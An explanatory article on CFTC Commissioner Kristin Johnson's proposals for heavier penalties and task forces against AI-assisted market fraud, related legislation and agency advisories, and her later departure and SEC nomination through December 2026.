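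Suppose the CFTC would normally seek a penalty equal to the gain. Under existing law, it could double the penalty for the cloned voice to $40,000 because of the AI, or seek more than eleven times the usual amount. For the trading program, it could raise the penalty from $10 million to $30 million. A $40 million penalty would need an act of Congress. If the CFTC already sought the full $30 million from manipulators who used older methods, it could add nothing for AI.

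The fake image is the most awkward case because the maximum penalty depends on the gain, not on other traders' losses. Suppose the person who posted the image made only $100,000, while other traders lost $50 million by selling in a panic. The maximum would still be $1,487,712, or about 3 percent of those losses. Even if everyone agreed that this was too low, the CFTC could need Congress to raise it.

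The agency can sometimes get around a low maximum by counting violations separately. Ten fraudulent calls to ten customers could count as ten violations, with a combined maximum of at least $2,272,200. Defendants may also have to give up their gains.

The CFTC's penalties can fall far below the maximum. In July 2026 it settled with a former congressman over his trades in an event contract, which pays out depending on whether something happens. According to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026), the CFTC alleged that he controlled the event. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Even the lower administrative maximum of $206,244 was almost twelve times his penalty. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that the Commission has plenty of room to impose heavier penalties in small cases,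 as Johnson asked.

### Whether the tool should matter

If one fraudster obtains $1 million with a cloned voice and another obtains the same amount from a similar victim by hiring a mimic, it is hard to see why the first should pay a larger penalty. The existing formula already allows for AI making a fraud larger, because a bigger gain raises the maximum penalty and more victims can mean more violations. An extra penalty for AI may therefore punish the same harm twice. It also fits poorly with Johnson's six principles, which do not single out AI.

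Johnson's argument about scope and damage only partly answers this objection, because both would justify a higher penalty whatever tool the offender used. Potential damage is a better reason for a heavier penalty. A person with voice-cloning software might prepare calls to 10,000 customers and get caught after the third. The losses of three victims would understate the danger of the scheme, so a regulator could reasonably consider the other 9,997 planned calls.

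Her strongest reason is that AI may make misconduct harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster can gain $1 million from one violation, cares only about money, and must return the gain and pay a penalty if caught. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty of just over $1 million makes the fraud unprofitable on average. If AI lowers that chance to 25 percent, the penalty has to exceed $3 million, and at 10 percent, $9 million.

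The legal maximum in this example is $3 million. Raising penalties up to that limit can make up for a moderate fall in detection, but once the chance of getting caught drops below one in four, restoring the deterrent requires Congress to raise the maximum or detection to improve. In practice, trading bans and the threat of prison also deter fraud, which changes these figures. Johnson gave no estimate of how often the CFTC catches fraud of either kind, so one can't work out from her speeches how much penalties should rise.

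The argument that offenders who are hard to catch should face higher penalties also supports a somewhat different policy from Johnson's. The CFTC could apply the higher penalty to any method that conceals misconduct, including shell companies and false identities. Using AI would then bring no extra penalty unless it helped hide the offense.

### The Justice Department and Congress

Johnson's proposal followed a similar announcement by the Justice Department. On February 14, 2024, nine days before the Bar Association speech, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at Oxford University that AI, like a firearm, can make a crime more dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI* (2024) reports the comparison. Monaco also said that existing law already covered AI crimes, and that price fixing with AI was still price fixing, according to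 the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Signals Tough Stance on Crimes Involving Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*.

Monaco said prosecutors would seek longer sentences for offenses that AI had made "significantly more dangerous", and that the department would seek changes to the sentencing rules if the existing ones proved inadequate. Her threshold was vague, but it would at least exclude a fraudster who used a chatbot only to check spelling. Johnson quoted it approvingly in May but did not adopt it as a test for civil penalties.

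In December 2023, before either of them spoke, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a more precise proposal in Congress, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act. It would have allowed the SEC to seek up to three times the usual penalty for a violation involving "machine-manipulated media", such as a deepfake. The office of Sen. Warner (2023) described the provision as covering violations in which AI is used, but the bill's text covered only manipulated media. The bill did not change the CFTC's penalties.

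The FAIRR Act would also have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable under securities law for the model's acts, as if he had committed them himself with the required state of mind, unless he had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar rule for derivatives, the CFTC would not need an email like Sarao's to prove intent when a program taught itself to spoof. The firm would have to show that it had tested and supervised the program properly. Such a rule would do more than a higher penalty to solve the problem of proof, but it could also make a firm liable for fraud that nobody there intended or knew about.

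Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on August 6, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. A summary of the *FAIRR Act* by the bill-tracking service PRIA lists SEC rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI, but no triple penalty.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the first version of a House bill on criminal penalties for AI-assisted fraud in 2024. FedScoop reported his argument that harsh punishment would deter people from cloning voices and faking videos for fraud. He and Representative Neal Dunn introduced the current version, the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), in November 2025. It would double the maximum fine to $2 million for bank fraud committed "with the assistance of" AI. The maximum fine for AI-assisted money laundering would generally rise from the greater of $500,000 and twice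 the sum involved to the greater of $1 million and three times that sum.

The bill would not lengthen the maximum prison terms for these crimes, which are already 30 years for bank fraud and 20 for money laundering. Some of its higher fines would also apply to mail and wire fraud committed without AI. Its test for AI is at least as loose as Johnson's, since using a chatbot to correct spelling would count as assistance. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. Representative Jay Obernolte put similar provisions into a broader draft, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. None of these criminal provisions would raise the CFTC's maximum civil penalties.

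### A task force of eight regulators

Johnson proposed an inter-agency task force in the February 2024 speech. Besides the CFTC and the SEC, it would include:

- the Federal Reserve System, the central bank, which also supervises banks;
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC);
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB);
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits;
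- the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac;
- the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA).

The group would advise the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in late 2023 as part of NIST. It would help the institute write guidelines, benchmarks and best practices for AI in finance, send it recommendations and evaluate its proposals. In April and May, Johnson added that the CFTC should lead in creating the group and that its members should share information about AI risks across the financial system.

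She wanted this partly because one company may answer to several regulators. A banking group might use the same AI model to approve loans, trade stocks and set margin on swaps. If each regulator asks for different tests and records, the group has to repeat the work, and no single regulator sees how much depends on the model. By sharing information, the regulators could agree on one set of tests and notice when many firms rely on the same supplier.

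The agencies could probably have set up such a group by agreement, without a new law. But it could not have bound them, and each would still have had to adopt its own rules. Johnson proposed no deadline, budget or power to demand data from firms. She pointed to the joint CFTC and SEC roundtables after the financial crisis as a model for deeper discussion with industry and academics.

All eight agencies already belonged to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis and the Treasury Secretary chairs. The 2023 FAIRR Act would have put the council in charge of coordinating on AI. The council would have had 180 days to report to Congress on threats and on gaps in each agency's rules, and would then have had to start work on its recommendations. Johnson's group would have been easier to start, but the council would have been legally required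 to report and act.

### A fraud unit inside the CFTC

Johnson separately proposed an AI Fraud Task Force within the CFTC to guard against misuse of AI in the derivatives markets. She had made the proposal by May 2, 2024, under the name "AI Fraud Enforcement Task Force". In December she said she would welcome the chance to develop it with the Division of Enforcement, which investigates violations and brings cases. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Calls for Collaboration, Highlights Known Risks of AI and Crypto* reports that she repeated the call at the University of Chicago in early 2025.

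The agency could have staffed this unit with existing employees. The unit would have had no new legal powers, and Johnson did not say how many people it needed or which cases it should take. The CFTC already employed surveillance analysts, forensic economists and trading investigators. A specialized team could have helped them recognize a cloned voice, preserve a trading model before its owner changed it, or connect complaints from victims of the same scheme. This would have addressed detection more directly than a higher penalty would. The team would also have cost money, and in the same December statement Johnson asked for more resources for supervision and enforcement.

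A bill in Congress combines elements of her two task forces. Representative Brittany Pettersen and five colleagues introduced the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025) in February 2025. It would create a group to study AI fraud against customers of banks and credit unions. The Treasury Secretary would chair the group, and its other members would be the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC, CFPB, NCUA and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The group would ask for public comments within 90 days of enactment, report to Congress within a year and disband 90 days after the report.

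This group would not help bring cases, as Johnson's fraud unit would. It would also leave out the CFTC, SEC and FHFA, which her inter-agency group would include, so no derivatives regulator would take part. Senators Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock introduced a Senate version in June 2025. The House bill had not advanced since it was referred to committee in February 2025, according to Legisletter's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*.

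## What became of the proposals, December 2024 to December 2026

The Request for Comment drew 26 responses. On December 5, 2024, four CFTC divisions followed it with a staff advisory on AI, which gave guidance instead of setting a new rule. Johnson wanted to develop her fraud unit with the Division of Enforcement, which was not one of the four.

### The staff advisory

The CFTC (2024) advisory is based on the idea that a firm's legal duties stay the same when it uses AI, whether it builds the system or buys it from a supplier. Staff expected firms to assess the risks of AI and update their controls. Staff then matched likely uses of AI to existing duties for the different kinds of firm the agency regulates. The table gives some examples.

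| Firm | Possible use of AI | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Predicting orders in order to allocate computer capacity | Keep trading open, competitive and efficient |
| Exchange | Spotting abusive trading | Keep enough compliance staff and resources to watch the market |
| Clearinghouse | Finding weak points in its cyber defenses | Follow accepted security standards, and answer for outsourced systems |
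| Clearinghouse | Finding failed trades | Complete settlement on time |
| Swap dealer | Calculating and collecting margin | Confirm that the system works adequately |
| Futures broker | Keeping account of customers' money | Hold that money separately from its own |
| Manager of a commodity fund | Drafting disclosure documents | Meet the disclosure rules in full |

Suppose a broker's AI system wrongly records $2 million of customers' money as the broker's own, and the broker spends it on rent and salaries. The broker has broken the rule on separating customers' money, and blaming the software is no defense. The CFTC could have brought the same case before the advisory existed.

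The advisory is not binding. Staff wrote that it created no new rules and represented only the views of the four divisions, not necessarily those of the Commission. Histed, Isaac and Valente, lawyers at K&L Gates, likewise concluded in *CFTC Staff Takes a "Measured First Step" in Artificial Intelligence* that it added no compliance obligations. It could still affect what firms do, because staff said they might raise AI in routine examinations. Staff also reminded exchanges and clearinghouses to tell the CFTC in advance about important changes to their automated systems. Those notices could give the agency some of the information Johnson had hoped to collect through a survey, but they would cover only changes and would not come from brokers or trading firms.

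Staff had reviewed the transcript of the April 2024 meeting at which Johnson's advisory committee discussed AI, but their advisory leaves out much of her framework. In it, they did not ask firms to be able to explain a model's decisions or to test models for bias, and they did not address the danger of many firms relying on the same model.

In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, CFTC chairman Behnam (2024) called the advisory "a measured first step" and credited it to a staff AI task force he had announced in November 2023. That group studied how firms use AI and the risks involved, so it was not the investigative unit Johnson had in mind.

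Johnson welcomed the advisory as an important step. She was pleased that staff had considered the public comments and had reminded firms that the rules apply however sophisticated their technology is. She also credited the advisory with warning against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, but its text never discusses the practice. A footnote does mention an earlier warning to customers about AI-driven fraud and scams.

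She thought the Commission could do more immediately, and repeated her calls for heavier penalties, the two task forces and more information from firms about their use of AI. The CFTC appears never to have adopted the penalty policy or created either task force. Johnson was still arguing for higher penalties in July 2025, which suggests there was no such policy by then. In September she still described cooperation among regulators on AI as something she had advocated.

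### A new administration and a shrinking Commission

On January 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after the advisory, President Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order had encouraged independent regulators to consider using all their powers against AI-related fraud and risks to financial stability, which is close to what Johnson was asking the CFTC to do.

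The revocation changed little in derivatives law, although Johnson lost a White House that wanted regulators to act on AI. CFTC staff had taken their definition of AI from the order, but the order had taken it from a 2020 statute that remained in force. The duties listed in the advisory come from the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC regulations.

The AI Safety Institute, which her proposed inter-agency task force was supposed to advise, also changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit was to work with companies on voluntary testing and standards, evaluate national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. The eight financial regulators could still have met and sent it advice, but guidelines for banks and exchanges were now less relevant to its main work.

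Behnam's departure in early 2025 reduced the Commission to two Democrats and two Republicans. On May 21, Johnson announced in *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson On Her Departure* (2025) that she would step down later that year. Prentice and Lang reported for Reuters that all four commissioners had by then said they planned to leave.

Within weeks only Johnson and Caroline Pham, the Republican acting chairman, remained. Two members were enough for a quorum, but Banking Dive noted that a vote on the budget or an enforcement action could stall if they disagreed. Johnson could therefore block a proposal but needed Pham's vote to pass one.

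Johnson also could not easily persuade Pham in private. The Sunshine Act requires agencies like the CFTC to deliberate in formal meetings. Two members of a five-member commission can usually talk informally because they are too few to decide anything, but Johnson and Pham were the only commissioners. Johnson said the law stopped her from discussing matters of substance with Pham outside formal meetings.

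Johnson might have left the CFTC earlier. In June 2024, the White House's *President Biden Announces Key Nominees* (2024) named her as Biden's choice for Assistant Secretary for Financial Institutions at the Treasury. The Treasury had just begun collecting public comments on AI in finance, an effort Johnson said she supported. The job would have put her in the department that leads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the existing forum for her eight regulators.

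Committee members at the Senate hearing had more questions for Christy Goldsmith Romero, another CFTC commissioner and Biden's pick to run the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, according to Blockworks' *Biden nominees emerge from Senate confirmation hearings unscathed*. The Senate did not confirm Johnson before Biden left office, and she stayed at the CFTC.

### Johnson's last day at the CFTC

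On August 26, 2025, Johnson announced that she would leave on September 3. Her term had expired in April, but commissioners may stay on after that. Prentice quoted her warning that in pursuing growth "it is critical not to dismantle the foundational resilience that supports financial stability".

She explained her concerns more fully on her last afternoon in office, in a conversation with Aaron Klein at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. Brookings' *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025) is an automated transcript of the event. When Klein asked which three achievements she was proudest of, Johnson named her work on AI first. She said regulators were so absorbed in cryptocurrency that they risked missing developments elsewhere, including how AI and crypto markets might combine.

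Her recommendations on AI had shifted somewhat. She wanted financial regulators to coordinate their expectations, train their staff, share more information, improve recovery after failures, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. She still warned that criminals would use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but did not repeat her calls for heavier penalties or a fraud unit. Her new recommendations are closer to her 2016 essay on cyber risk than to her 2024 enforcement proposals.

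Johnson also said the CFTC was using AI in its own surveillance. Analysts who can process very large amounts of data can more easily see how separate orders are connected, which she said makes it easier to bring cases such as spoofing. Klein noted that saying AI can catch offenders is different from saying it does. She answered that it was in use, but that confidentiality limited what she could say. She gave no figures, so her remarks are evidence that the agency had such tools, but not of how well they worked.

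The CFTC had meanwhile lost what Johnson called a significant percentage of its workforce, including enforcement staff. She worried most about losing senior people. She said a lawyer who can draft the documents for a stock offering may be unable to negotiate a swap, and the agency could not quickly replace people with 10, 20 or 30 years of experience in derivatives. Junior lawyers would also have fewer people to learn from.

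These losses made her AI Fraud Task Force harder to create. By September 2025 the agency would have had to take investigators for it from a smaller division. Congress was also considering giving the CFTC authority over some crypto markets. Johnson said that if the agency got this authority, it should immediately get more staff and technology, including AI.

She was equally worried about the lack of commissioners. She argued that when both parties have members on a commission, they have to test their views against each other, and regulation changes less from one administration to the next, so companies spend less on adapting. She wanted the CFTC to return to five members and said it probably needed more Democrats and more Republicans.

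Johnson cited the example of Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC in the 1990s and wanted to investigate the largely unregulated swaps market. Born met fierce opposition, and swaps later helped cause the financial crisis. The episode supports Johnson's case for independent regulators better than her case for bipartisan ones. As Klein noted, Born's opponents included Alan Greenspan, who chaired the much more powerful Federal Reserve, so a different mix of CFTC commissioners might not have helped.

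LedgerX, a derivatives company owned by the crypto exchange FTX, was a better example for her view that regulators should set safeguards in advance. When FTX went bankrupt in 2022, LedgerX was solvent and its owners could sell it. Johnson partly credited the conditions the CFTC had attached to LedgerX's license. She complained that the agency had since begun granting licenses without such conditions.

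After leaving the CFTC, Johnson became a professor at George Washington University's law school. Her GW Law page, *Kristin Johnson*, also lists a visiting professorship at the London School of Economics and a research fellowship at Cambridge.

### AI policy under Michael Selig

Johnson's departure left Pham alone on the Commission until Michael Selig, a Republican, became chairman in December 2025. Selig was still its only commissioner in November 2026. The agency continued to operate and settle cases with one commissioner. Johnson had needed her colleagues' support to adopt a policy, but Selig could have adopted a penalty policy or created a fraud unit like the ones she proposed without another vote.

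His agency instead focused on building AI to police the markets. Johnson had favored this too, in the Cohen Lecture and again at Brookings. Starting there is reasonable, since a heavier penalty has no effect on offenders the agency never finds. But surveillance software cannot replace supervision or solve the problem of proving intent.

In October 2026 Selig spoke of a "grounded" approach to trading by AI agents. Johnson had raised agentic AI as a risk in July 2025 but proposed no rule specifically for it. She meant her six principles for any trading technology, so they could cover such agents.

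The concerns about staff and vacancies that Johnson raised at Brookings persisted over a year later. In November 2026, the Senate Agriculture Committee questioned two CFTC nominees, Matthew Rowland and Nathan Anonick. Senators asked them about staffing cuts as well as event contracts, according to Basis Desk's *Senate Panel Questions CFTC Nominees on Prediction Markets* (2026).

### The SEC nomination

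The White House sent Johnson's SEC nomination to the Senate on November 12, 2026, along with other nominations (*Nominations Sent to the Senate*, 2026). Almazora (2026), in *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats*, reported that Trump had not previously picked a Democrat for the SEC or the CFTC in his second term. Johnson would take the seat last held by Caroline Crenshaw, for a term ending on June 5, 2029, according to EconoTimes' *White House Sends Four Nominees for CFTC and SEC Seats to Senate* (2026).

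At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on November 19, senators asked Johnson and the other SEC nominee, Steven Levine, about AI, prediction markets and tokenized stocks (digital tokens that represent shares). On tokenized stocks, Johnson wanted the SEC to replace a temporary exemption with a formal rule after public comment, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Nominees Back Rulemaking for Tokenized Stocks* (2026), an AI-written news story. At Brookings, she also called for public rulemaking on prediction markets and on a pending question about foreign firms. If she took the same view of AI penalties, she would favor a regulation over the informal policy she requested in December 2024.

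At the SEC, Johnson would serve under Paul Atkins, a Republican who has mostly discussed AI as something to encourage. In June 2025, the SEC under Atkins withdrew a proposed rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest in their predictive software. Two months later it created an AI task force to bring the technology into the agency's own work, whereas the similarly named unit Johnson had proposed would have pursued people who misuse AI.

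Atkins told the Senate Banking Committee on February 12, 2026, that he was considering a "sandbox-like environment" for AI. FedScoop reported that he was answering a question about a bipartisan bill, sponsored by Senator Mike Rounds, that would allow AI testing at financial regulators without enforcement. Atkins said the sandboxes would focus on investor protection. According to EY's *Senate Banking Committee questions SEC Chair Atkins* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, presented the hearing as part of a move from "regulation by enforcement" to clear rules that keep innovation in the United States.

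In a sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product under agreed limits and holds off enforcing certain rules. For example, a broker might offer an AI investment adviser to 500 customers for a year and report every error to the SEC. The regulator would see how the system behaves before millions of people use it, and the broker could test it without risking a lawsuit over a rule written for human advisers.

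Johnson could support parts of this. She has long wanted regulators to understand the technology that firms use, and the heavier penalties she proposed were meant for people who deliberately use AI to commit fraud, not for firms that test it openly. But a sandbox would give regulators information only about firms that volunteer, and firms with the weakest controls have the least reason to volunteer. Her approach would also conflict with the sandbox if the trial product harmed some of the 500 customers after the SEC had agreed not to act.

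The Banking Committee approved Johnson's nomination by 24 votes to 0 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *特朗普任内首现两党SEC提名 银行监管重点浮现* (2026), attributed the support for her to her reputation as a relative moderate who had worked well with Republicans at the CFTC. If the Senate confirms both Johnson and Levine, the SEC will have three Republicans and one Democrat, so Johnson would need at least two Republican votes to pass anything on AI.

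As of December 2, 2026, the full Senate had not voted. If it does not vote before the new Congress convenes in January, the nomination will generally return to the White House, and the president would have to resubmit it.
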